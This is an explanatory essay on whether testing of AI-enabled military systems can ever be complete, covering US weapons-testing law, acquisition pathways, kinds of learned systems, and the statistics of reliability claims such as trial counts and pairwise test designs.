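# Whether testing of AI-enabled military systems can ever be complete, and what open-ended certification means for defence acquisition

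## How a weapon is tested before it is bought in quantity

Before a government buys a weapon in large numbers, it uses test and evaluation to find out whether the weapon works. The United States does this in a fixed order. Engineers test a design while they develop it, a factory builds a small batch, ordinary military users try that batch in realistic conditions, an independent office reports on the results, and an official decides whether to order the rest. Congress has written the later steps into law, in wording that implies testing comes to an end.

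This arrangement is harder to apply to systems that contain machine learning. An AI-enabled system is a military system in which at least one function depends on a machine-learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by an engineer. Nobody can work out such behaviour from a specification, and the software, the enemy and the surroundings all keep changing after the last test. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, studied the problem for the Air Force and concluded in *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) that the test processes used successfully for most Air Force weapons for 70 years fail on AI. How far that is true depends on the process and the kind of AI system.

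Since 2025 the Department of Defense has also called itself the Department of War, so both names appear in recent documents. The Congressional Research Service describes the new name as a secondary designation under an executive order, and the statutes still use "Department of Defense". In November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department's buying system would become the Warfighting Acquisition System, with "portfolio acquisition executives" replacing program executive officers, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

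### From prototype to full production

Suppose the Navy wants a new anti-ship missile that uses no machine learning. The Defense Acquisition University's *Operational Testing* lists three formal decision points that the programme must clear in order. Milestone A lets contractors mature the technology and build prototypes. At Milestone B, the Navy signs development contracts and the contractor completes the design.

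Most developmental testing happens in this second phase. Engineers burn the motor on a stand, carry the seeker (the sensor that finds the target) under an aircraft, fire a few instrumented rounds, and compare each measurement with the figure in the contract. If a result does not meet the requirement, the designers change the missile and the engineers test it again. Live-fire testing also starts early, on components, and builds up to firing missiles with the real warhead at a target that resembles the ships they have to sink.

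Milestone C allows production to begin, but only at a low rate. Under the U.S. Code, this small first batch is meant to supply units for operational tests, set up a production base, and let the factory speed up in an orderly way "upon the successful completion of operational testing". For a major programme, the Pentagon's independent test office, rather than the Navy, decides how many missiles to buy for the tests.

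Those missiles have to be "production-representative" under the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the instruction that now governs this stage. The factory must assemble them with the parts, tools and manufacturing processes it intends to use at full rate, and load the software it intends to ship. The reason is statistical, though the instruction does not describe it that way. The few dozen test missiles are a sample of thousands that nobody will fire until a war, and a hand-built prototype would be a poor sample. For the same reason, the programme has to report any major change in the manufacturing process to the testers, who judge whether it affects their plans.

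The next stage is initial operational testing, which the Navy assigns to its Operational Test and Evaluation Force, a command separate from the office buying the missile. Sailors with ordinary training load, launch and maintain the weapon against decoys, jamming and whatever else the enemy is likely to use. The contractor's staff may take part only as far as they would in combat. If the testers lose or fail to collect required data, the test does not count as complete unless the independent test office waives the requirement. Robin Locksley, who left as director of the Navy command in June 2026, described the command's vision as "to prevent discovery in combat" in DVIDS's *Operational Test and Evaluation Force hold Change of Office Ceremony*, a release from the military's own news service.

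The independent test office then analyses the data itself and reports its findings, and an official decides whether to begin full-rate production. A missile that fails goes back to the engineers, and one that passes goes to the fleet. The fleet declares initial operating capability once an ordinary unit can use the missile effectively. It declares full operational capability, often years later, once the missile can do everything the Navy bought it to do. According to the National Academies, full operational capability "represents completion of a system's T&E and development efforts".

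The Department of Defense calls for follow-on testing when someone modifies a system, when its performance degrades in service, or when it faces a new environment, mission or threat. Follow-on tests may also have to confirm that the maker has fixed earlier faults. If the missile gets a new seeker in its eighth year, the Navy tests it again. The instruction also calls for "more dynamic" follow-on testing of systems that will evolve quickly, and gives AI-enabled systems as an example. It doesn't specify how often to do this testing or what should trigger it, and it refers testers to a separate manual for how to conduct operational tests on AI-enabled systems.

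### The test office and the law

Congress created the Pentagon's independent test office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983, after members began to worry that poorly performing weapons were entering service after inadequate tests. Each service wrote its own requirements, ran its own programmes and tested the results, so the people who judged a weapon worked for the service that wanted it. The new Director would be independent of the services.

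The office approves the test plans for major programmes, watches the tests, and draws its own conclusions from the data, but it does not usually run the tests itself. It had 173 weapon programmes on its oversight list in 2025, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog. Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office's staff that year. The office also used to publish its annual findings, but Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that it had removed all its public reports from its website, and that two members of Congress had written to Hegseth to object.

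The Director's strongest power dates from 1989 and is now in section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces. Older documents cite it as section 2399. Under it, a major weapon programme "may not proceed beyond low-rate initial production" until its initial operational testing "is completed". The U.S. Code still had this wording on 12 November 2026.

Congress put several safeguards around this sentence. Testing cannot begin until the Director has approved the plan and its funding in writing. An assessment that rests only on computer modelling, simulation or programme documents does not count. When testing is over, the Director must report an opinion on whether the tests were adequate and whether they confirm that the "items or components actually tested are effective and suitable for combat". A system is effective, roughly, if typical users can accomplish the mission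 with it, and suitable if they can keep it running, which covers reliability, maintenance, safety and training. Congress must receive the same report as the Secretary of Defense, so that nobody can soften it on the way. The department may not make its final decision to go past low-rate production until both have received the report.

Section 4171 requires testing to be complete and Congress to have the report before the final production decision, but it does not require the report to be favourable. A Secretary who reads that a missile is ineffective may still order two thousand of them, though Congress would know about the finding. The section also does not stop the department from using a system before that decision. If the department sends a system on operations or makes procurement money available before then, the Director must report "as soon as practicable". The section covers only the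 largest programmes.

Still, Section 4171 assumes that testing ends. Testing "is completed", the Director reports "at the conclusion of such testing", and a "final decision" follows. This is a reasonable way to write a law for the anti-ship missile. Missile number 2,000 comes off the same line as the tested rounds, with the same parts, and what the Navy learned about those rounds remains true of it for years. Propellant ages and enemies improve their decoys, but slowly enough for follow-on testing to keep up. The Director's opinion covers the items "actually tested", and for the missile it hardly matters that these are a few dozen rounds and not the whole stock. It matters much more when the maker can replace the software overnight. Section 4171 requires no new approval when that happens. The department's own rules provide for follow-on testing, but a fielded system does not lose its approval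 under the section if those tests are late.

### Other approvals

Operational testing is only one of the hurdles. The programme manager has to work out which certifications the system needs and when, and to plan the tests for them together with the rest. The main approvals are these:

- Airworthiness: engineers in the service certify that an aircraft, or anything that hangs from one, is safe to fly.
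- Safety: specialists list the hazards to crews and bystanders, and an accountable official accepts the ones that remain.
- Cyber authority to operate: an authorising official accepts the risk of running the system on military networks.
- Senior review of autonomous weapons: under a Pentagon directive (number 3000.09, in its 2023 version), top officials review certain weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves, before development and again before fielding.
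- Legal review: military lawyers check that a weapon is lawful under the law of war.

Many systems also need an interoperability certificate, which shows that they can exchange data with other forces. Unusually, the Department of Defense requires it before fielding any upgrade as well as any new capability, so a system that changes often must be recertified often.

### Three ways to buy

The missile took the major capability pathway, the classic one of the Pentagon's six, with Milestones A to C and the full sequence of tests. Two of the others matter for AI because they tie decisions less closely to tests.

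Congress created the middle tier of acquisition in the defence act for fiscal 2016 as a faster route to deliver capabilities within two to five years. Its rapid prototyping branch is for new technology that a programme can turn into a usable prototype, and its rapid fielding branch is for designs that need little further development. Federal News Network's *Here are key acquisition provisions in 2025 NDAA* reported that the defence act of December 2024 made the route a permanent part of Title 10. The act also let a programme that has fielded a capability this way keep improving it without starting again as a new programme.

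Middle-tier programmes hold an "operational demonstration" instead of the initial operational test that the missile went through. The Department of Defense wants the demonstration planned and run like an initial operational test if the system is going straight into service, but accepts a preliminary evaluation if the system will move to another route first. Follow-on testing does not apply to the middle tier, which is odd because the route now allows continued iteration. Staff of the independent test office told GAO that the services could use the route to avoid certain testing requirements, though GAO did not identify a faulty weapon that had got through as a result. Military Times, citing the same audit, reports that the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier programmes in February 2026.

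Because copying a program costs almost nothing, the software route has no low-rate production batch and no full-rate production decision that depends on a test. Congress provides for this route in the U.S. Code's *Software acquisition pathways*, which covers software and some associated hardware. The department's rules require a programme to deliver a first working version within a year of committing its funds, and new capability at least once a year after that. Testers work within the development team's automated pipeline and observe tests as they run, including tests of versions that nobody intends to deploy. How heavily they test a release depends on how critical it is to the mission. A lighter "operational assessment" can support a minor release, but it cannot replace initial operational testing for the programme as a whole.

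This is the nearest thing in current US practice to approval without an endpoint, and Congress has been adding to it. Section 218 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025 according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*, covers an alternative test pathway for designated programmes. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* describes it as a pathway for "new warfighting capabilities". A more cautious analysis in War on the Rocks noted that certain software and fast-moving programmes get access to such a pathway but no guarantee of it. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would amend the section by replacing a reference to software and covered hardware with one to the software route. Congress had not passed a defence act for fiscal 2027 when the Congressional Research Service last reported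 on it.

### Four kinds of AI-enabled system

"AI-enabled" covers systems that differ a great deal in how long a test result stays true of them.

The same anti-ship missile could carry a seeker with an image-recognition model, which its makers train before delivery and then freeze. The model is easier to test than hardware in one respect, because every copy computes the same thing from the same image, whereas motors vary from one to the next. But the images change, for example when the enemy repaints a ship or the missile flies in a haze that the training pictures did not include. The National Academies committee regarded it as certain that models in service will meet conditions missing from their training data and then behave in ways nobody anticipated. The old test sequence still fits a frozen model fairly well, as long as its users remember which conditions the tests covered.

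Most working AI keeps changing after it enters service. The committee describes a cycle in which developers monitor a model in use, collect the cases where it goes wrong, retrain it and release a new version. A periodically retrained system is therefore a succession of models, each of them a new test article, meaning the exact version of the hardware and software that testers put through a trial. The cycle also needs equipment that a missile programme never had to buy, because ships and aircraft must record what their sensors saw and get the data home. Units far forward in a war will often lack the bandwidth to do this, and the committee thought that some would have to retrain and retest their models in the field. Such models can also enter service outside the usual acquisition process. The Air Force, for example, added capabilities from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding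 objects in surveillance imagery, to an intelligence network that was already in service.

Other systems learn in use, so their parameters change without a new release from the maker. An example would be a jammer that learns by trial and error, during a sortie, how to confuse an unfamiliar radar. Two such jammers can leave the factory identical but differ after a week with different squadrons, which makes a test of one weaker evidence about the other. The rule that test articles must be production-representative helps little here, because the factory standard describes only each jammer's initial state.

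The newest kind is the language-model agent. A model produces text, and the software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as a database search, a calculation, a message or a supply order. The agent also has a memory, made up of notes from earlier tasks that go back into the model as input. Even if the core model is as fixed as the one in the missile's seeker, the agent's behaviour can change as notes accumulate or an administrator connects a new tool. The supplier can also replace the model behind the interface. To test an agent that plans resupply for a brigade, a tester would have to fix the model, its instructions, its tools and its notes at a single moment, although the notes would change by the next morning.

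## What it would mean for testing to be complete

People who disagree about whether testing of an AI-enabled system can ever be complete often mean different things by "complete". Testing is exhaustive when testers have tried every input the system could receive. It is statistically complete when they have shown a stated failure rate at a stated level of confidence. It is legally complete when they have held the events the rules require and the responsible official has judged them adequate. It is decision-sufficient when no further test would change what officials decide. Testing of an anti-ship missile without machine learning is legally complete after a few dozen shots, though nobody has ever tested one exhaustively.

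### Exhaustive and statistical completeness

Exhaustive testing is impractical even for machines much simpler than a neural network. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra considered a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, about 18 million billion. Each multiplication took tens of microseconds, so trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. Images have far more possible values. A thumbnail 32 pixels square, in 256 shades of grey, can take 256^1024 forms, a number with nearly 2,500 digits. Most of these are noise that no camera would record, but nobody can list the remaining images to test them all.

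The obstacle to complete testing is the number of possible inputs and has little to do with learning. As the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, a programmer can prove a function correct by trying every input if the set of inputs is finite and small. The same is true of learned models. A model that takes two 8-bit sensor readings has 65,536 possible inputs, and a laptop could test them all almost at once, provided someone knows the right answer for each.

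Mathematical proof can sometimes replace testing every input. Formal methods check whether a program satisfies a precisely written property for every input in some range. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of Neurify, a tool researchers used to verify safety properties of a network of 10,000 neurons. Large language models are orders of magnitude bigger. Most such proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while many models run on coarse approximations. The property must also be one that engineers can write down precisely. They can do this for a limit on how sharply a system may turn, but not for what makes a ship a warship in terms of pixels.

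A statistical standard is less demanding. Testers draw a sample of cases, count the failures, and infer that the true failure rate lies below some figure. A lower figure requires more trials. A frozen model can meet this standard, but the inference covers only the population that the sample came from, and for a seeker that population is the scenes it will meet in a future war. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a paper from a nonprofit research centre that works for the Pentagon, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) concluded that statistical sampling will not work for advanced autonomous systems. They wrote that nobody is likely to know the relevant distributions, "even in the absence of an adversary". An adversary makes the problem worse, because an enemy who finds the one paint scheme in a thousand that fools the seeker will use it on every ship.

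Testers can complete statistical testing on a specified collection of scenes, but they have to judge whether the war will resemble those scenes, because no sample size can settle that.

### Legal and decision-sufficient completeness

Legal completeness is the easiest kind of completeness for an AI-enabled system to reach, because it describes what testers and officials did. The condition in the U.S. Code that initial operational testing "is completed" applies to major weapon programmes with or without machine learning. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), from the Department of Defense's independent test office, gives procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

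Autonomous weapons also face the senior review before fielding, in which officials must verify the "adequacy and completeness" of testing. The review also requires a demonstration that the weapon can be reprogrammed fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Officials therefore certify that testing is complete while also checking that the programme can correct problems the tests missed.

Decision-sufficiency is closer to what commanders and programme managers usually want. Suppose analysts working alone find 70 of every 100 vehicles in a set of surveillance images, and a trial shows that with an AI aid they find 85, give or take five. Another few hundred images could hardly reverse the choice between them. Decision theorists put it this way: a further test is worth running only if

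(expected value of the best choice after seeing the result) − (value of the best choice now) > cost of the test.

If no plausible result would change the choice, the left-hand side is zero. But suppose the same aid now passes targets to a weapon, and officials would reject it if it ever mistook a hospital for a headquarters. The trial measured how many vehicles analysts found, but the decision now depends on whether the aid would make that mistake.

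The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) takes roughly this view. How much testing is "necessary and sufficient" depends on urgency, on risk (including the risk of going without the system) and on how predictable the system has to be. It also depends as much on users as on developers and testers, and users will judge the system against whatever they had before. An official of the independent test office raised the question "How much testing is enough?" with the report's committee. He acknowledged that the office's established test designs were insufficient for AI and that it had no equally proven replacements. He said one of the office's main aims was to make sure "intolerable outcomes" do not occur, although someone would first have to define them for each system.

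Under the decision-sufficiency definition, testing is sufficient before it begins if the Secretary would field the weapon whatever the results. The definition is therefore useful only if someone writes down in advance which results would stop the programme.

### Whether software had already broken the rule

A sceptic can reply that none of this is peculiar to AI. Dijkstra concluded from the multiplier that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". The services have fielded weapons that depend on software for decades without trying every input. Sparrow and colleagues note that the services also field hardware containing explosives after analysis has put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million, or one in ten million, although nobody could run enough trials to show a rate that low. On this view, AI makes an old problem bigger,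 and testers should keep doing what they have always done, with more care.

Dijkstra also argued that engineers who treat the multiplier as a black box can only sample it, and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Their only hope, he wrote, is to open the box and use its structure. He wanted programmers to build programs out of parts that they could show to be correct one at a time. Each part has to be very likely to be correct, because if each of N parts is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of roughly p^N. A program made of a thousand parts, each with a 99.9% chance of being correct, has about a 37% chance of being correct.

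Most of this remedy is unavailable for learned models. Engineers can read every number in a neural network, but those numbers generally have no straightforward meaning in terms of the problem, as the Department of Defense observes, so reading them doesn't show which inputs the network will treat alike. Testers of ordinary software measure structural coverage, the share of the program's statements and branches that their tests have run, and then investigate the parts that no test has reached. A presentation at a workshop of the NRC, the US nuclear safety regulator, listed structural coverage among the essential methods that do not work for neural nets. In a simple network, a single image triggers nearly every multiplication, so one test would score close to full coverage and show almost nothing.

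Testing alone has never proved software correct. For conventional software, other evidence made up for the limits of testing, but much of that evidence is missing for a learned model.

### Range at one altitude, accuracy in one light

Testers of physical systems made up the difference in their own way, by interpolating between test points. The Pentagon research office that wrote the 2025 guidebook argues that AI differs in kind because testers can't do this with machine learning. It says comprehensive testing of a system with very many possible states requires testers to describe the limits within which the system will operate, interpolate between test points and extrapolate beyond them, which they can't do with machine learning for "lack of predictive underlying theory". The office's undated web page, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence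 Enabled Systems*, is milder, saying that comprehensive testing "has become challenging" and that traditional test designs "may be insufficient".

Suppose the anti-ship missile flies 40 kilometres when launched from 5,000 metres and 60 kilometres when launched from 10,000 metres, but nobody has launched it from 7,500. A straight line between the two results gives an estimate of 50 kilometres. The true curve may bend, but range depends heavily on drag, and drag depends on air density, which falls smoothly from about 0.74 kilograms per cubic metre at 5,000 metres to 0.41 at 10,000. If engineers can use this physics to put a limit M on how sharply the curve bends (its second derivative), then the straight-line estimate is wrong by at most M × (gap)² / 8, where the gap is the difference between the two test altitudes. With M at 0.3 kilometres per square kilometre and a gap of 5 kilometres, the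 error is below one kilometre.

Engineers also know from physics where the method breaks down. Performance can change abruptly near the speed of sound, so testers fire extra shots at those speeds. Similarly, human factors research has found that radio conversation suffers sharply as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. The Department of Defense cites both as exceptions that engineers understand well.

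If the frozen image classifier in the missile's seeker identifies ships correctly in 94% of images at noon and 90% at dusk, the halfway figure is 92%, but no law of optics limits how far accuracy in early evening can differ from that. It depends on how the network classifies images with low sun, glare on the water and long shadows across a deck, and the training set may have contained few of them. According to the Department of Defense, in most cases no theory predicts where a learned model's equivalents of Mach 1 and 200 milliseconds will be. Failures may be scattered throughout the tested range, whereas testers expect them at the edges. Testers who find the conditions in which the classifier fails must also describe them to a crew, which is harder than giving a minimum altitude.

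This undermines design of experiments, a standard method in which testers choose a modest set of conditions and fit a smooth curve through the results. The method uses the scatter at the tested points to estimate the error between them. The department warns that, for learned models, the method tends to overestimate predictability and miss the worst cases.

A typical neural network's score changes continuously with the pixels of its input, and some constant L exists such that a change of size δ in the image moves the score by at most L × δ. This bound has the same form as the missile's guarantee, but L may be too large for it to be useful. The simplest way to bound L is to multiply together the most each layer can amplify a signal, and fifty layers that can each double it give 2^50, or about 10^15. Engineers can find tighter bounds for small networks, and can sometimes prove that no tiny change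 to a given image would alter its label. But images of the same ship at noon and in the evening differ by much more than that, so such a proof for one doesn't cover the other. The label also changes abruptly when the score crosses a threshold, even if the score changes smoothly.

Average accuracy is easier to predict between tested conditions than a single answer. Imagine 1,000 ships, each photographed repeatedly as the light fades. Between any two light levels, accuracy can change by no more than the share of ships whose label changes from right to wrong or back. If these changes are spread through the evening, accuracy changes gradually and closely spaced measurements will track it. If no label goes from wrong back to right as the light fades, accuracy between the two measurements must lie between their values, 90% and 94%. Either condition can fail. Many labels change together when they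 share a cause, such as a camera that switches to infrared at a set light level, and a network can mislabel a ship at sunset and label it correctly again at dusk.

Testers can also narrow the gaps between tested conditions, because an extra image costs almost nothing, while an extra live shot uses up a missile. This works well for a single variable. But ten variables, such as haze, sea state and viewing angle, at ten levels each give ten billion combinations, and most of the images would have to come from simulation. The Department of Defense cautions that a simulation may leave out features that people ignore but a network relies on. The department knows of no way to validate a simulation for conditions where live data are absent and behaviour may be highly nonlinear.

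"No theory" is thus too strong for a model's average performance in conditions that testers have sampled densely, but about right for its worst failures. The department recommends testing these separately. A planned grid of test conditions may be enough to measure average performance. A red team, whose members play the enemy, searches for the worst failures and uses each result to choose its next attempt. The red team can find failures, but it can't show that none are left.

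The interpolation argument also proves less about AI than its proponents suggest. Ordinary software doesn't allow interpolation either, since a program that multiplies 3 × 4 and 3 × 6 correctly may still get 3 × 5 wrong. The new difficulty is that AI components lack the readable structure that lets programmers reason about untested cases in ordinary software.

### Testing for as long as the system serves

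Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center from 2018 to 2020, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, which would hold even if testers could fill every gap. He said testing can no longer be a "one and done" hurdle before deployment because AI needs regular updates, especially in a war, when the enemy is trying to corrupt it. Without updates, he said, it will "go stale" and could be worse than having no AI at all.

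According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Shanahan contrasted the Air Force's old practice of upgrading software in blocks every couple of years, and testing each block in stages, with updates that "may be happening in hours and days, not months and years". He doubted that every update could go back to a central test facility during a war, and wondered whether combat units should have their own qualified AI testers.

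The National Academies committee called for a "radical shift" to testing throughout design, deployment and sustainment. It found no clear line between developmental and operational testing for AI, or between initial and follow-on operational tests, the stages that the law and the Pentagon's rules rely on. May Casterline, a co-chair of the committee and a data scientist at Nvidia, told Federal News Network that the Air Force's series of test milestones is too slow for models that developers keep retraining. Testing throughout a system's life is now close to official doctrine. In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, a briefing for the Pentagon's developmental test office, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) urged the department to stop thinking of testing as a single event. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, also recommended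 treating it as "a continual process".

Shanahan was speaking at the launch of Josh Wallin's CNAS report *Safe and Effective* (2025). Wallin's main worry about completeness was that nobody can test AI in every combination of circumstances, so "there are always going to be edge cases". He said there would be more of them when drones, boats and command systems from different programmes work together with fewer people in the loop.

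He also described what happened when the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency moved its dogfighting AI from a simulator, where it had easily beaten a human pilot, into a real aircraft with a safety pilot aboard. The test pilots switched it off because of many of the novel manoeuvres that had excited its developers in simulation. The simulator results may have been accurate, but they did not account for a pilot aboard who could switch the AI off. CNAS therefore wants operators to work with developers from the start, and to help choose and revise the measures that testers use.

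Wallin did not want every system treated this way. He argued that an AI system for personnel paperwork needs different tests from a weapon, and that putting them together will slow both. The CNAS report proposes that the department identify systems by the characteristics that cause new assurance problems, without waiting for an agreed definition of AI, and write contracts that require suppliers to disclose which parts use AI techniques with those characteristics.

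Lifelong testing still needs stopping rules. The National Academies committee agreed with the independent test office that a system performing mission-critical or safety-critical tasks should go through a new operational test, a "mini-OT", before each substantive update enters service. Later versions would usually need less testing than earlier ones, depending on how much had changed. Each test has to end before the update can enter service, and someone has to decide each time that there has been enough testing to support fielding the update.

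### Systems that can still be finished

The case for lifelong testing assumes that the system changes, but many systems do not have to. The National Academies report counts continuous learning among the major differences between AI and older systems, but a later chapter says that most current AI models "do not learn by themselves in the field". Retraining creates a need for regression testing (repeating earlier tests to check that what worked still works), but people choose whether to retrain. An operator can decline to, accepting the staleness that Shanahan warns about.

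Some kinds of AI are also easier to test completely than others. The committee calls it straightforward to prove that a route-planning algorithm is correct, but this is not the case for a neural network that detects targets. The Department of Defense regards AI that follows rules written by people as "just software". Sparrow and colleagues saw no new difficulty in systems that act on simple thresholds or combine a few sensors, such as anti-lock brakes, because the number of possible states stays small. Developers can make a learned model somewhat easier to test completely by building physical laws into it, which helps to keep its behaviour within known bounds. The committee warned that testers must then check that the assumptions behind those laws hold in operations.

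Testing of a bounded, frozen system can therefore be legally complete, and statistically complete for the conditions named in the system's approval. Keeping the system within those conditions is a separate problem, which engineers address with operating limits and monitors. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) combines continuous testing, which it lists among its methods, with "task-based certifications", which it lists among the things that test data should support.

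Testers could finish testing the missile's frozen seeker in this way. They could finish testing the agent that plans a brigade's resupply only if its operators locked its tools and model and wiped its notes after every task, but the agent would then be much less useful to the brigade because it would not remember previous deliveries.

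## How many trials a reliability claim needs

Testers can calculate in advance how many trials a statistical claim needs. Suppose the Navy wants evidence that the frozen image classifier in the anti-ship missile's seeker misidentifies fewer than one ship in a hundred, and the classifier correctly identifies every ship the testers show it. The number of ships they need to show it depends on the failure rate they want to rule out and on how much risk they will accept that a bad classifier passes by luck.

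Call the classifier's true failure probability p. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A classifier that fails exactly 1% of the time could therefore get through n trials by luck with probability 0.99^n. Testers who want 95% confidence run enough trials to push that probability down to 5%. For any confidence C, they need (1 − p)^n to be no more than 1 − C, and taking logarithms gives

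n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p),

rounded up to a whole trial. For 1% at 95% confidence this is −2.9957 / −0.01005, or 298.1, so the Navy needs 299 trials without a failure. When p is small, 3/p is close enough for mental arithmetic.

If the classifier gets one ship wrong, the testers need more trials to support the same claim. A classifier that just misses the requirement now has two ways to get through on luck, with no failures or with exactly one, so (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) has to be no more than 5%. That raises the number of trials by more than half:

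| Failure probability to rule out, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The confidence level is a convention, and changing it changes the number of trials needed. The 1% claim takes 459 failure-free trials at 99% confidence but only 69 at 50%. At 95% confidence, a classifier with a failure rate of 1% or worse will pass the test no more than one time in 20. This does not mean that a classifier that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the requirement.

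The same rule often rejects good systems. A classifier that fails once in 200 trials has half the failure rate the Navy allowed, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Even one that fails once in a thousand will fail at least once in about a quarter of such tests. Statisticians call the chance of rejecting a good system the producer's risk, and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. Testers can reduce both at once only by running more trials.

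By this standard, the few dozen live shots that a missile programme can afford support only a weak claim. Thirty hits in thirty shots rule out a failure rate above about 10%. The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred video frames of one frigate on one afternoon are closer to one trial than to 300, because whatever confuses the classifier in the first frame will probably confuse it in the rest. The testers must also use a single version of the model, since a result may no longer hold after the maker changes it.

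### Five conditions at four levels

The missile will meet ships in different light, haze, sea states, ranges and viewing angles. Dividing each of these five conditions into four levels gives 4^5 = 1,024 combinations. Running 299 trials on a random mixture of them would support a claim only about the average failure rate over that mixture, and about three-quarters of the combinations would get no trial. To show a failure rate below 1% in every combination, the testers need 299 × 1,024 = 306,176 trials with no failures. A classifier that failed once in a thousand trials in every combination, ten times better than required, would still fail at least one trial in about 265 of the combinations.

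A computer can quickly run a frozen classifier on 306,176 images, but it is hard to collect that many independent, correctly labelled images of the right ships, including enemy ships in heavy seas at dusk. Running that many trials with live missiles is not feasible.

Combinatorial designs drastically reduce the number of trials. Five conditions with four levels each form ten pairs of conditions, and each pair has 16 possible settings, which makes 160 pairs of settings. Every trial fixes all five conditions and so covers ten of these pairs. Sixteen trials can therefore cover all 160 if no pair repeats, and mathematicians know an arrangement that achieves this, which testers call a pairwise design.

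If the seeker always fails at a particular setting or pair of settings, one of the 16 trials will expose it. The design can therefore find simple faults, such as a camera mode that does not work in haze, with few trials. It is much less effective at finding faults that require three conditions together. The 16 trials cover 160 of the 640 possible triples of settings, so they miss three out of four such faults. Covering every triple takes 64 trials, covering every group of four takes 256, and covering all five together takes the full 1,024.

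A pairwise design also does not measure a failure rate. If a pair of settings fools the seeker one time in five, its single trial will miss the problem four times in five. Even if the 16 trials were a random sample, 16 passes would only rule out a failure rate above about 17%. Analysts who want rates can fit a statistical model in which failure depends on each condition and each pair of conditions. The model has 106 numbers to estimate instead of 1,024, so a trial in one combination also counts as evidence about others.

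Both savings depend on only low-order interactions mattering, meaning that conditions cause trouble singly or in pairs and hardly ever in larger groups. That is plausible for a program whose branches each test one or two conditions, but it may not hold even for ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, wrote that software fails on "specific, non-obvious combinations of events" rather than under too much of some identifiable stress, as a beam does. They did not say how many events such a combination usually has.

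The assumption is even weaker for a learned classifier. Testers describe a scene by its light, haze and range, but the network responds to thousands of pixel values together. The Department of Defense lists sensitivity to small changes in input and the huge number of parameters among the reasons test teams struggle to generalise from particular tests. An odd arrangement of deck cargo could fool the network even though none of the five conditions describes it. Testers can check the assumption by trying some three-way combinations and seeing whether the pairwise model predicts the results. They may well catch a bad model, but they can still miss a rare three-way fault.

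### Failure rates too low to test

The number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the permitted failure rate, and for the most dangerous functions it becomes impractically large. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight computer allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a computer would run for an average of ten billion hours between failures, so a tester with one copy would wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure, and a tester with 10,000 copies would wait 114 years.

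One shortcut to a reliability estimate is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on fewer than 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the reliability target, and the last would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years. The same calculation for five other programs gave between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

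Another shortcut is redundancy, in which three teams write separate versions of a program and the computer uses the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, runs once a second and fails independently of the others, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, Butler and Finelli calculated, the system's chance of failing in an hour could be as high as one in a hundred. Testing can't establish independence at this level, because two versions might share a fault that appears once in ten million hours, and a century of trials would probably miss it. In the best-known experiment, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independent programs would have. Two ship classifiers from different suppliers could also fail together if their makers trained them on much the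 same pictures.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by another route. They found that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run without failure for a time t should give it an even chance of running without failure for another t. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of a further 9,000 is one in ten. An observer who starts out more confident will get a better figure, but most of it will come from that initial confidence. They found that to end up with a median time to failure of a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, an observer essentially has to believe in the million hours at the start.

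A supplier's good record gives only limited support to a reliability claim. If a development method has worked on all n of its previous projects, and one knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it works on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five successes out of five give 86%, well short of what a flight-control computer needs. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but also recognises that showing ultra-high reliability by such testing is very difficult.

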